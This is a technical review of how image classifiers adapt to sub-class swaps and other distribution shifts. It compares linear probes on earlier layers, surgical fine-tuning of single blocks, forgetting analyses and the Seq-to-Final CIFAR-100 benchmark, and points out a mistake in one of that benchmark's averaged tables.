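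### Classifiers on earlier layers

If the last features are not enough, an earlier layer may still contain what they lack. Each layer computes its output from the one below, so it can lose information but cannot add any. It can also rearrange the information so that weighted sums can use it, as with the distance from 2 in the example of vehicle lengths. An earlier layer therefore contains at least as much information about a bus as a later one, but in a form that may be harder to use.

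Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (OOD means out-of-distribution), tested this trade-off by freezing a network, attaching a linear classifier to each layer, and comparing the best earlier layer with the last one. With plenty of labelled target data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last layer by 16.8 points on digits with misleading colours, 6.3 on a version of CelebA with several misleading cues, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100. In vision transformers, the differences were only +1.1 points on the digits, +1.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and −0.2 on corrupted CIFAR-100. The small gains may not be real, since the best of several layers tends to beat any single layer by chance alone.

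With ample target data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.0% using features from the layer just before the last and 93.9% using those from the last layer, so the last layer had evidently discarded nothing useful. With 3% of the target data or less, however, earlier layers did better by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on the version with several cues. Earlier features therefore helped on Waterbirds because a classifier could learn to use them from fewer examples.

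Earlier layers helped even when Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers on source data and used target data only to choose the layer. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 82.0% for the best earlier layer and 56.0% for the last. Uselis and Oh suggest that distances between features explain the gap. In the last layer, new pictures from rare groups lay unusually far from the training pictures of the same group, but they lay much closer in the middle layers. This fits the idea that the last layers specialise in the training data.

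The "subpopulation" shifts in these datasets change the proportions of groups that the source already contains, and none replaces one sub-class with another. The results therefore only suggest that a network trained on bicycles might have usable features for buses in its earlier layers. Retraining the middle layers is a different remedy because it can create new features as well as find existing ones.

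### Large pretrained models

Most of these networks were trained on about a million images or fewer, and far broader training should make missing features rarer. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when worst-group accuracy rose consistently as they moved to larger pretraining datasets. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained only linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features, amounting to less than 0.01% of the model's parameters, and achieved higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, averaged over five benchmarks. The method infers the hidden groups, trains a classifier to predict them, and sums the classifier's weights for the groups under each label. Retraining the output layer of a broadly trained model can therefore help a great deal when the problem is misleading cues.

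*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of linear probes, which tested 15 pretrained vision models on 18 datasets, using labelled training examples from each. A DINOv3 network with 307 million parameters scored 99.7% on flowers and 92.0% on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100. It scored 67.1% on iWildCam, which has wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and 5.1% on RxRx1, which has microscope images of cells.

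The CIFAR-100 score suggests that such a model could adapt easily to a swap within that dataset, given labelled target pictures. A network whose output layer can tell buses, streetcars and trains apart has features that distinguish them. This does not quite guarantee success with the coarse labels. In the example of vehicle lengths, an output layer could assign the three fine labels correctly but not the two coarse ones, because length was the only feature. With a thousand features and a hundred compact clusters, a weighted sum can usually separate any grouping of the clusters.

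This inference does not seem to have been tested directly. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the BREEDS experiment on a large pretrained model with labelled pictures of sub-groups new to the model.

Low scores on wildlife and cells could mean that features are missing or that the task is hard for any model, and comparisons with retrained networks can help tell which. In *DataS^3* (2025), linear probes on a pretrained vision transformer generally did much worse than a fully fine-tuned ResNet, except on GeoDE, a collection of everyday objects. The paper attributes the poor results on street trees, wildlife and driving scenes to their distance from the pretraining data. That comparison involves two different network designs, whereas *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) probes the same model before and after adaptation. On iWildCam, probes on the frozen features of SigLIP2, a model pretrained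 on images and text, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 11.3. The score was 21.4 after the model was trained further on images and their metadata. On satellite images, accuracy for the worst group rose from 30.0% to 36.8%.

So the shortfall persists even with very broad pretraining when the target pictures are unlike the pretraining data. But these datasets mostly change the kind of picture rather than cleanly swapping the sub-groups under a label.

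Linear probing is not always the better choice when labels are scarce, although scarcity is the usual reason for preferring it. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark of infrastructure in overhead images, cut the training data to 30% and found that fine-tuned pretrained models kept more of their performance than linear probes did.

Part of the shortfall comes from where one attaches the probe. Odonnat and colleagues tried every layer and several points inside each one. The best location improved DINOv3's score by 5.8 points on iWildCam and 4.9 on RxRx1, but by only 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Across the 18 datasets, harder datasets tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.87). These gains are upper bounds because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location by its test accuracy. That location was usually inside a layer, at a point that generally has more dimensions than the layer's output, which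 may account for some of the improvement.

Broad pretraining does not fully remove the problem of misleading cues either. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested a DINOv3 model on objects in unusual surroundings. With an output layer trained in the standard way, accuracy was 23.9 points lower in the most unusual surroundings than in typical ones. Adding training pictures with objects pasted into unusual scenes reduced the gap to 6.0 points, but no variant of this training closed it while the features stayed frozen. Training the whole network on similar pictures eliminated the gap (−0.8 points), so the 6.0 points apparently came from the features, even though the model had learned them from about 1.7 billion images.

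## Which layers have to change

If a network's features don't work well enough on new sub-groups, at least one layer below the output layer has to change, but not necessarily all of them. Surgical fine-tuning, which trains one block of layers and freezes the rest, is a way to find out which layers need to change.

### Training one block at a time

For the swaps in Living-17 and Entity-30, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has four blocks of convolutional layers below its output layer, on the source data. They then fine-tuned it on 50 labelled target pictures per class, 850 in all for Living-17 and 1,500 for Entity-30. They compared tuning a single block or only the output layer with tuning the whole network. For each option, they tried three learning rates and used further target pictures to pick the best rate and decide when to stop. They repeated everything with three random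 seeds.

They did much the same for corrupted images, reversed labels and two datasets with misleading cues. The table gives accuracy on the target. The last column is the gain, in percentage points, from training only the best part of the network instead of all of it. The standard error of the gain is calculated as if the two sets of runs were independent.

| Shift | Best part to train | No adaptation | All layers | Best part only | Gain (standard error) |
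|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 2.9 (0.9) |
| Corrupted ImageNet | First block | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | 0.9 (0.1) |
| Living-17 | A middle block | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 0.4 (0.8) |
| Entity-30 | A middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 1.9 (0.8) |
| Reversed CIFAR-10 labels | Output layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | 7.9 (0.4) |
| Waterbirds | Output layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | 1.9 (1.7) |
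| CelebA | Output layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | 4.0 (1.5) |

The best part to train matched the level of the shift, as Lee and colleagues had expected. But the gains on the two swaps are weak evidence that training a single block works better than training the whole network. On Living-17 the gain is smaller than its standard error. On Entity-30 it is more than twice its standard error, but with three runs per option the usual 5% test requires a ratio of about 2.8. The comparison also slightly favours the single block because it was picked as the best of five options. It is safer to conclude that training one middle block did about as well as training the whole network, which still means most of the layers could stay unchanged.

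Retraining a middle block still involves many parameters. The four blocks of a ResNet-50 have about 0.2, 1.2, 7.1 and 15 million parameters, so repairing a swap involved at least five times as many trainable parameters as repairing a corruption. This is only weak evidence that a swap needs a larger change, because the experiment did not look for the smallest part of a block that would be enough.

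Lee and colleagues also tested a less artificial shift, in which a model that classifies land use from satellite images has to work in Africa, where buildings differ in shape and spacing. They had 62 labelled African images, one for each kind of land use. Training only the last three attention blocks of a CLIP vision transformer raised accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 38.9%. With a larger CLIP model and a different optimiser, full fine-tuning reached 52.9% and training the last three blocks reached 52.4%. Freezing most of the network does not always help, even with very little data.

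### Why training every layer can do worse

Full fine-tuning can do worse than surgical fine-tuning, even though it can make all the same changes. Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues gives a case where this happens, for a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v · Bx. The source inputs lie in only some directions of the input space. Half of the target inputs come from the source, and half lie in new directions at right angles to it. The correct output is the same linear function of the input everywhere, and the network already computes it perfectly on the source.

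In a small example of what goes wrong, the network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the correct output is x₁ + 2x₂. In the source, x₂ is always zero, and the network starts with v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The only training example from the target is x = (0, 1), with correct output 2.

If only the first layer changes, b₂ rises to 2. The weight b₁ stays at 1, because x₁ is zero in the training example. The network's output is then correct for every input.

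If both layers change, v and b₂ rise together until their product is 2. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps v² − b₁² − b₂² constant, so training ends at v ≈ 1.60 and b₂ ≈ 1.25. The network's output is then correct for the new direction, but for the old input (1, 0) it is v · b₁ ≈ 1.60 instead of 1, because both directions share the outer weight v.

The general proof works the same way. There are enough target examples to cover all the new directions, but fewer examples than source directions, so some source direction is missing from the sample and the first-layer weights in that direction do not change. The output there stays correct only if v keeps its old value. If it does, and the source outputs are still right, the conserved quantity forces the weights in the new directions to have the same total length as at their random start. That length has zero probability of being correct.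 Training both layers therefore leaves an error at every moment, while training only the first layer ends with no error.

The theorem fits an added sub-group better than a replaced one. The error it guarantees is on source inputs, which still make up half of the target. If the target contained only the new directions, training both layers could also reach zero error. Living-17 and Entity-30 replace every sub-class, so the theorem explains their results only to the extent that the new sub-classes depend on old features that 50 pictures per label fail to cover. The theorem also cannot explain why a middle block should do best, because its network has only two layers.

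In another experiment, Lee and colleagues damaged a network at a known depth. They took a three-block ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, added random noise to the weights of one part, and retrained one part at a time.

| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
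| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Output layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the wrong part usually worked badly. Retraining everything was clearly worse than retraining the right part in only one case, when the noise was in the first block. The best block to retrain may not be where the shift is. In the last column, the noise was in the output layer, but retraining the third block repaired the damage just as well. A repair within one block was certain to exist in this experiment, because removing the noise would be one, but such a repair may not exist for new sub-groups.

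### Choosing the layers in advance

Trying each block in turn takes a training run per block and extra labelled target pictures to compare the results. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues tested a rule that needs only one run. For each group of weights θ they computed

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖,

where g is the gradient of the target loss with respect to those weights. A high ratio means that the loss is pushing hard on weights that are small. At every pass through the data, they rescaled the ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied each group's learning rate by its ratio, so that groups with low ratios hardly moved.

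On the swaps, this worked about as well as finding the best block by trial, reaching 93.5% on Living-17 and 80.6% on Entity-30. When the labels were reversed, it recovered only 1.8 of the 7.9 points that separate full fine-tuning from retraining the output layer. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it did no better than full fine-tuning.

A stricter test of a similar rule gave a negative result. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) divided a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers and used the gradients on misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures to choose three groups to retrain. Pasichnyk had claimed in an earlier version of the paper that this method identifies the right layers. But when all 35 possible sets of three were tried, the chosen set came 11th, which a random choice would match or beat about 31% of the time. The ranking still had some value, since sets that included the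 top-ranked group removed 6.2 errors on average, while the other sets added 1.4. Retraining the lowest-ranked groups did the most harm. The experiment involved no shift, so it does not refute the results on Living-17 and Entity-30, but Lee and colleagues did not compare their rule with every combination of layers.

Other rules choose layers by different measures. *Emoception* (2026), which concerns video from computer games, first fine-tunes the whole network, finds the layer whose weights changed most, then starts again and trains only that layer and the classifier. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) picks layers of a language model by how similar each layer's output is to its input, which requires no gradients.

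The layers that such methods select depend on the task. Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, start with every layer trainable. During training, they track the Fisher information for each group of weights, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the predictions, and freeze the group when the distribution of these values settles. On several image classification tasks, the input and output layers of a DINOv2 network stayed trainable longest, almost the reverse of the pattern for sub-group swaps. The classification tasks bring new kinds of image and new labels, so there is reason for both ends of the network to change.

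The best layers to change also depend on the training objective. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) repeated the block-by-block comparison, this time fine-tuning a ResNet-18 to treat demographic groups equally. Changing the first block typically worked best, whereas Lee and colleagues had found the output layer best for removing a gender cue from hair-colour predictions.

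### Pretraining on the "new" sub-classes

The main objection to the results on swaps is that the network had already seen the target sub-classes. Lee and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which supplies those sub-classes for both tasks. The source training was also brief, lasting five passes through the data, three of which changed only the output layer. By comparison, Santurkar and colleagues trained their networks for 300 passes on the Entity tasks and 450 on Living-17.

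Before any adaptation, the pretrained ResNet-50 scored 80.7% on the Living-17 target, while the one Santurkar and colleagues trained from scratch scored 58.2%. The difference was smaller on Entity-30, at 58.6% versus 51.2%.

Retraining a middle block may thus have been enough because the network only had to recover features it once had. This would also explain why new output weights worked less well than a new middle block. An ImageNet network already separates all the sub-classes with weighted sums of its last features, so new output weights should have worked at least as well if those features had survived intact. The gap suggests that the source training had disturbed the later features and that retraining a middle block partly restored them. Learning an entirely new sub-group could require changes in more layers, or in different ones.

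Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the Living-17 experiment with a CLIP vision transformer, which was trained on captioned web images rather than ImageNet labels. They divided the model into the first two layers, four blocks and the last two layers.

| Part trained | Accuracy on the Living-17 target |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6% |
| First layers | 74.6% |
| Block 1 | 75.3% |
| Block 2 | 81.6% |
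| Block 3 | 86.1% |
| Block 4 | 82.9% |
| Last layers | 72.6% |
| All | 77.3% |

The best single block beat full fine-tuning by 8.8 points, far more than the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.4. This is much better evidence for surgical fine-tuning than the ResNet-50 result. The model had not been trained on ImageNet labels, but it had still seen the animals, since its training pictures came from the web and certainly included polar bears.

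The type of pretraining can also change which layers seem best to train. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that linear probing did better than full fine-tuning on new kinds of images when the starting weights came from supervised training on ImageNet. The advantage disappeared with weights from self-supervised training, which uses images without their labels. The paper attributes the difference to information about the test data leaking in through the labels, and recommends self-supervised weights or training from scratch. If such a leak can reverse the ranking of linear probing and full fine-tuning, it could also change which blocks seem best to train.

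Santurkar and colleagues used networks that avoid the objection, but they retrained only the output layers. A direct test would be to train a ResNet-50 from random initial weights on the Living-17 source and then compare the blocks on 50 target images per label.

### Forgetting the old sub-group

An older experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues is closer to a clean test, although it measures something else. They trained small networks on one set of CIFAR-100 sub-classes, then on another set with the same labels, such as motorcycles in place of bicycles. They describe no pretraining, so the second set was apparently new to the networks. They trained on each set for 60 or 90 passes, enough to fit every training picture, then examined which layers had changed and why accuracy on the first set had dropped.

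First, they compared each layer's outputs before and after the second round of training. Let X and Y be tables of these outputs for the same pictures, with one row per picture and each column shifted to average zero. Their similarity is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the outputs differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. In all three network designs, the early layers stayed similar and the later layers changed substantially.

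A layer can change a lot without needing to, so the second test is more informative. Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lowest layers during training on the new sub-classes and found that this barely reduced accuracy on them. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that the first layers can stay as they are after a swap, and here pretraining on ImageNet cannot be the reason. Ramasesh and colleagues always froze layers from the bottom up, so their test does not show whether training a middle block would have been enough with the later layers frozen.

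The third test reset layers to their values from before the second round of training. Resetting the highest layers restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while resetting the lowest layers restored little. The paper presents this test for a different design, in which the network learns five CIFAR-10 classes and then five others, with a separate output layer for each set. The test therefore supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly for sub-group swaps.

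In that CIFAR-10 design, the network kept much of its old knowledge. A ResNet's accuracy on the first five classes fell from 77.1% to 59.2% after training on the other five, but a linear classifier using the outputs of all the internal layers brought it back to 75.9%. The same classifier reached 42.0% on an untrained network. After the second round of training, the classifier relied less on the last layers and more on earlier ones.

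To explain when forgetting happens, Ramasesh and colleagues analysed a simplified network that keeps its features fixed during the second round and changes only the output weights. Write g_μ(x) for feature μ of picture x. One step of gradient descent then changes the scores of an old picture x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L(f(x′), y′)/∂f, with Θ(x, x′) = Σ_μ g_μ(x) g_μ(x′).

The first sum is over the new training pictures x′ with labels y′, η is the step size, and L is the loss. The overlap Θ is large when two pictures share strong features, and the derivative is large when the network is wrong about the new picture. An old picture's scores therefore change only if it shares features with new pictures that the network still gets wrong.

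Suppose a network has learned "vehicles 1" from bicycles and "vehicles 2" from rockets, and the new sub-group of "vehicles 2" is lawn-mowers. Because lawn-mowers have wheels and a handle, the network gives them a 90% probability of being "vehicles 1". If the overlap between a lawn-mower and a bicycle is 1 and the step size is 0.1, one training step on a lawn-mower lowers the bicycle's score for "vehicles 1" by 0.09 and raises its score for "vehicles 2" by the same amount. Each score would change by only 0.001 if the network already gave lawn-mowers a 99% probability of being "vehicles 2", and not at all if there were no overlap.

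Forgetting is therefore mildest when the new pictures are either very different from the old ones or nearly the same, and worst in between. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by blending the pictures and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions, and found that forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

In a sub-group swap, it also matters which label the similar pictures have. If motorcycles share features with bicycles, training on motorcycles raises the score for "vehicles 1" on both, which protects accuracy on bicycles. Accuracy is at risk when the new sub-groups with similar features belong to other labels. In the experiment that changed only the small and medium-sized mammals, the large carnivores (bears and leopards) lost the most accuracy of the four unchanged labels, because pictures with features similar to the bears' had been added under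 other labels.

Similarity here means similarity of features, which depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained on only two kinds of object forgot less after learning two more objects than after learning two animals. The pattern reversed when a network was first trained on two animals and two objects together, as it then forgot less about the categories unlike the new ones. Training had not required the first network to distinguish animals from objects, so its features for the two overlapped.

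The formula is exact only for linear probing, because real networks also change their features during training. But it is still a reason to mix some old pictures into the new training data if the model must keep recognising bicycles. Ramasesh and colleagues found that this method, called replay, reduces forgetting mainly by keeping the later layers stable. They found the same for elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights in proportion to their importance for the old task.

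### Simulators and robots

Two studies from 2026 use the depth or location of fine-tuning to diagnose a shift. One of them, *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, uses a network that predicts the flow of air around a wing section. The network first trained on about 255,000 simulated flows around one family of wing shapes, and was then adapted to another family with 1,000 new examples over the same range of air speeds and angles. This resembles a sub-population shift, since the task is fixed and the shapes are new. The table gives the average error in lift for one sample of the data.

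| Part trained | Share of the network's weights | Lift error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.495 |
| Normalisation and output layers | 0.05% | 0.0566 |
| Small added modules, old weights frozen | 5% extra | 0.0412 |
| Decoder, which turns features into a flow map | 35% | 0.0399 |
| All | 100% | 0.0387 |
| All, from random starting values | 100% | 0.0537 |

Training only the normalisation and output layers was no better than training from scratch. The study concludes that the new shapes do more than rescale existing features. The pretrained features were still valuable, as shown by the error of 0.1117 when the same added modules were used on a frozen network with random weights.

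Whether the smallest repair counts as a failure depends on the comparison. The network's error on new shapes from its original family was 0.0266. Training the normalisation and output layers recovered 94% of the drop, the same measure applied earlier to output layers on the BREEDS tasks. The BREEDS results might likewise look less favourable if compared with a network trained from scratch on the same target pictures. The problem of conflicting labels does not carry over to the wing shapes. A bus and a streetcar can share features and still need different labels, whereas similar wing shapes mostly produce similar flows.

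In the robot models of Syed and colleagues, new objects changed the action head as well as the vision encoder, while reworded instructions mainly changed the language part. For all 25 combinations of model and shift, the region that changed most was the same on a second benchmark. This supports the idea that different shifts affect different parts of a network. But the regions of a robot model are designed to do separate jobs, unlike the blocks of an image classifier.

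Concentrating the trainable parameters in one region of the model worked poorly when several things changed at once. Syed and colleagues compared methods with the same number of trainable parameters in a simulated test that combined new objects, appearance, layout and instructions. On the largest model, putting all the trainable parameters in the region that had moved most gave a success rate of 56.1%. Spreading them evenly gave 62.4%, and dividing them according to each region's estimated need gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% of full fine-tuning. The ranking was the same for the other four models. Real changes of sub-groups often bring new backgrounds and lighting, so training a single middle block may work less well on them than on a clean benchmark.

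On a real robot arm, full fine-tuning transferred poorly to a new scene, as Theorem 1 would suggest. After 20 demonstrations with teapots in place of a kettle, the fully fine-tuned model succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts in its training scene but only 8 of 30 in a new one. The selectively tuned model succeeded in 26 and 21, respectively. All methods trained for ten passes, and Syed and colleagues note that stopping full fine-tuning earlier might have narrowed the gap.

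## A CIFAR-100 sequence in which sub-classes are replaced step by step

The experiments so far changed the sub-groups once. In practice, the sub-groups may keep changing, and whoever maintains the model usually still has the data from earlier stages. Ji and colleagues built the Seq-to-Final benchmark for this situation. In a doctoral thesis that includes the benchmark, *Characterizing Variation in Healthcare across Time and Providers using Machine Learning*, Ji (2024) explains that they built it because medical data change over time and data from the current period are limited.

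The benchmark gives a classifier a sequence of datasets and scores it only on the last one, so it does not penalise a model for forgetting how to recognise bicycles once they no longer appear in the data.

### The four steps

The sub-population sequence uses the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 as labels. Each label starts with two of its five sub-classes, gains a third, and then twice swaps an original sub-class for a new one.

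| Step | Pictures | Kinds of "vehicles 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | Bicycles, motorcycles |
| 1 | 4,000 | Bicycles, motorcycles, pick-up trucks |
| 2 | 6,000 | One of the two-wheelers, pick-up trucks, buses |
| 3 | 4,000 | Pick-up trucks, buses, trains |

None of the three final sub-classes is present at the start, but only trains are new in step 3, the last step. If the sub-classes at each step are equally common, the earlier steps supply about 167 pictures of pick-up trucks and 100 of buses, and step 3 adds about 67 each of pick-up trucks, buses and trains. The final adaptation is therefore much milder than a direct swap of two-wheelers for buses and trains, and milder than the BREEDS tasks, where every target sub-class is new.

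Ji and colleagues report accuracy over the final mixture but acknowledge that accuracy on particular sub-populations may matter more in real applications. A network that labelled 65% of pick-up trucks and buses correctly but only 41% of trains would average 57%, so a good final score doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the newest sub-group.

All 20 labels change at the same pace, which is unlikely outside a benchmark. In *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, Pegeot (2025) found that pictures of human-made objects changed most over time and those of natural things, such as animal species, changed least. In real data, "vehicles 1" would probably change much more than "small mammals". Pegeot also found that even a strongly pretrained model needed regular updates.

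### Accuracy at the last step

Ji and colleagues trained 12 networks from random initial weights: four plain convolutional networks, four DenseNets and four ResNets. The plain networks pass each block's output to the next block. DenseNets also pass each layer's output to later layers in the same block, and ResNets add each block's input to its output.

The benchmark compares 16 ways of using the older data. Pooling trains one model on all four steps. Full fine-tuning trains on the 16,000 pooled images from the first three steps, then trains every layer on the 4,000 from the last. A variant of full fine-tuning trains the output layer first and then the whole network. The oracle trains on 20,000 images from the final distribution, the same number as in the whole sequence.

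The table compares the sub-class sequence with two built from CIFAR-10. In one, the red tint grows at every step. The other first rotates the pictures, then adds slight noise, and finally reverses the labels. Each figure is the average accuracy of the 12 networks on 5,000 test pictures from the last step.

| Sequence | Last step's data alone | All steps pooled | Full fine-tuning | Output layer first, then all layers | Oracle |
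|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-classes replaced | 40% | 48% | 51% | 51% | 55% |
| Growing red tint | 55% | 65% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Label reversal at the end | 54% | 19% | 61% | 64% | 66% |

Fine-tuning beat training on the last step alone by 11 points after the sub-class changes and by 12 after the tints, so older data helped about as much in both cases. Yet two thirds of the older pictures in the sub-class sequence show sub-classes that were gone by the last step. Those pictures may have taught the networks useful features, but no run left them out, so their contribution is unknown.

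Pooling fails after a label reversal because 16,000 of the 20,000 pictures carry the old labels. In that case, training the output layer first gains three points over ordinary fine-tuning, as expected when the old features still work and only the labels have changed. On the sub-class sequence, it gains nothing on average. Two pooling methods designed to handle differences between steps did no better than ordinary pooling on that sequence. One is meant to find features that work at every step, the other minimises the loss on the worst step, and both scored 48%.

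By these averages, fine-tuning falls four points short of the oracle after the sub-class changes and one point short after the tints. The gap comes almost entirely from one network design, so it gives only limited support to the claim that a sub-group swap needs a larger change.

### The plain convolutional networks

The next table separates the four plain convolutional networks from the eight DenseNets and ResNets. Step-by-step fine-tuning trains on the source and then on each later step in order, instead of pooling the first three steps.

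| Sequence and networks | Last step's data alone | All steps pooled | Full fine-tuning | Step-by-step fine-tuning | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-classes, DenseNets and ResNets | 40% | 54% | 57% | 55% | 58% |
| Sub-classes, plain networks | 39% | 36% | 40% | 49% | 48% |
| Red tint, DenseNets and ResNets | 55% | 68% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| Red tint, plain networks | 54% | 58% | 63% | 62% | 62% |

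On the DenseNets and ResNets, fine-tuning came within about one point of the oracle after the sub-class changes and within about one and a half points after the tints. This difference is too small to rank the shifts. Five of these eight networks matched or beat the oracle when the output layer was trained first, even though the oracle had about twice as many pictures of the final sub-classes.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the plain networks gained almost nothing from the older sub-class data, scoring 40%, one point above training on the last step alone. Step-by-step fine-tuning raised them to 49%, and each of the four networks gained between 4 and 11 points. This problem with ordinary fine-tuning did not occur when the same networks were tested on red tints.

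The number of parameters doesn't explain this. The smallest DenseNet, with 1.2 million, reached 56% by ordinary fine-tuning, while the largest plain network, with 1.6 million, reached 40%. Perhaps the plain networks could not fit four or five dissimilar sub-classes under one label at once. They did do worse when trained on all the steps pooled together than on the last step alone, and step-by-step training never presents more than three sub-classes per label at a time. But step-by-step fine-tuning also had the advantage of more tuning, because Ji and colleagues tried three schedules for changing the learning rate between steps.

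They conclude that the order of the historical data can generally be ignored. For sub-class changes, ignoring it works for the DenseNets and ResNets but would have lowered the plain networks' accuracy by nine points.

### Two averages that look swapped

The benchmark also tests *side modules*, small trainable layers that run alongside a frozen network. If a frozen block computes B(x), the adapted network uses

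B(x) + S(x),

where only S learns from the last step. One version gives every block a side module with a single convolution. The other uses a side module as large as the block itself.

The summary table lists 55% for the one-layer version on the sub-class sequence, which matches the oracle, and 50% for the block-sized version. The results for individual networks suggest that the table contains a mistake, but not that the two numbers were swapped.

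The 55% averages only the eight DenseNets and ResNets, whereas the 50% covers all 12 networks. A block in a plain convolutional network has only one convolution, so the one-layer and block-sized versions are the same, and the detailed table leaves the block-sized entries for these networks blank. One gets the printed 50% only by filling those blanks with the one-layer results.

| Networks averaged | One-layer side modules | Block-sized side modules |
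|---|---|---|
| As printed | 55% | 50% |
| All 12 | 49% | 50% |
| DenseNets and ResNets | 55% | 55% |

The same mismatch affects the other sequences. For red tints, the printed averages are 68% and 66%, but the two versions are nearly equal when compared on the same set of networks.

The mistake matters because Ji and colleagues treat a method as matching the oracle if it comes within two points. Among the methods that ignore the order of the steps, only one-layer side modules meet this standard on the sub-class sequence in the printed averages, and none does once the average is corrected. Their broader conclusion still narrowly holds, since ordinary fine-tuning remains within two points of the best method over all 12 networks.

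The side modules also help show how large a change the swap needs. In ResNet-18, one-layer modules for the four blocks have about 1.6 million weights, assuming the usual 3 × 3 filters, which is a seventh of the size of the network. With the original blocks frozen, the modules reached 57% accuracy on the sub-class sequence, the same as fine-tuning the whole network, so ResNet-18 could adapt to the new mixture without any change to the old weights in its blocks. The modules also matched full fine-tuning after the tints and the label reversal, so these results don't suggest that sub-class changes need more capacity than the other shifts. But 1.6 million weights is a lot for a tint, which 64 biases can almost undo. A fair way to test whether sub-class changes need more capacity would be to shrink the modules until accuracy fell, and compare the sizes at which this happened for each shift.

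Another reason Ji and colleagues are sceptical of side modules is that adding a correction to a block's output is less flexible than changing the block itself. A module the size of the block can therefore do less than fine-tuning with the same number of parameters, so poor results from a small module would not prove that the required change is large.

### Distances between the steps

To estimate how far the data had moved, Ji and colleagues compressed the pictures by *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which pixel values vary most. They described each picture by its position along at most 100 of these directions and then computed a *Wasserstein distance*, the cost of turning one collection of pictures into another by matching them as cheaply as possible:

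W = (min_T Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)^½.

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are compressed pictures from the two collections, and T is how much of each picture in one collection is matched to each picture in the other. The published formula takes the square root of plain distances, whereas the standard Wasserstein-2 measure uses squared distances. If the code follows the published formula, the ratios below understate the differences in plain distance. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that matched pictures were 2.25 times as far apart.

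Two samples from the same distribution contain different pictures, so the distance between them is not zero. Ji and colleagues therefore divided every result by the distance between the training and test pictures of the last step. A score of 1 means that an earlier step's pictures are as far from the last step's test pictures as the last step's training pictures are. The scores below are computed by matching pictures only within the same label, so they estimate the change in P(X|Y).

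| Sequence | Step 0 to last | Step 1 to last | Step 2 to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-classes replaced | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Growing red tint | 1.46 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| Rotation, noise, label reversal | 1.64 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Label-dependent rotation | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.47 |

The sub-class scores are just as low when the matching ignores labels. By this measure, replacing both original sub-classes under every label produced no visible shift.

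Ji and colleagues suggest that pictures of different sub-classes may have similar colours, perhaps because they share backgrounds or other properties. Buses and trains, for instance, both tend to appear against roads, buildings and sky. This is plausible, but the label reversal suggests that the measure would miss a large change in content anyway. Between steps 2 and 3 of that sequence, the pictures under every label are replaced by pictures of something else, with aeroplanes and trucks swapping labels, yet the score is only 1.12.

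Ordinary variation among photographs can hide a swap of sub-classes. Suppose matched pictures from the same distribution are 10 units apart, and the swap adds a difference of 2 units at right angles to the existing differences. The new distance is √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2, an increase of 2%. Those 2 units could still determine a network's predictions if they always separated one label from another.

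The scores for label-dependent rotation have the opposite problem. The two middle steps look furthest from the last because their pictures have black corners. The corners disappear at 90 degrees, so the unrotated source pictures seem closer to the target than those rotated by 60 degrees. The measure responds strongly to these corners and hardly at all to the difference between an aeroplane and a truck.

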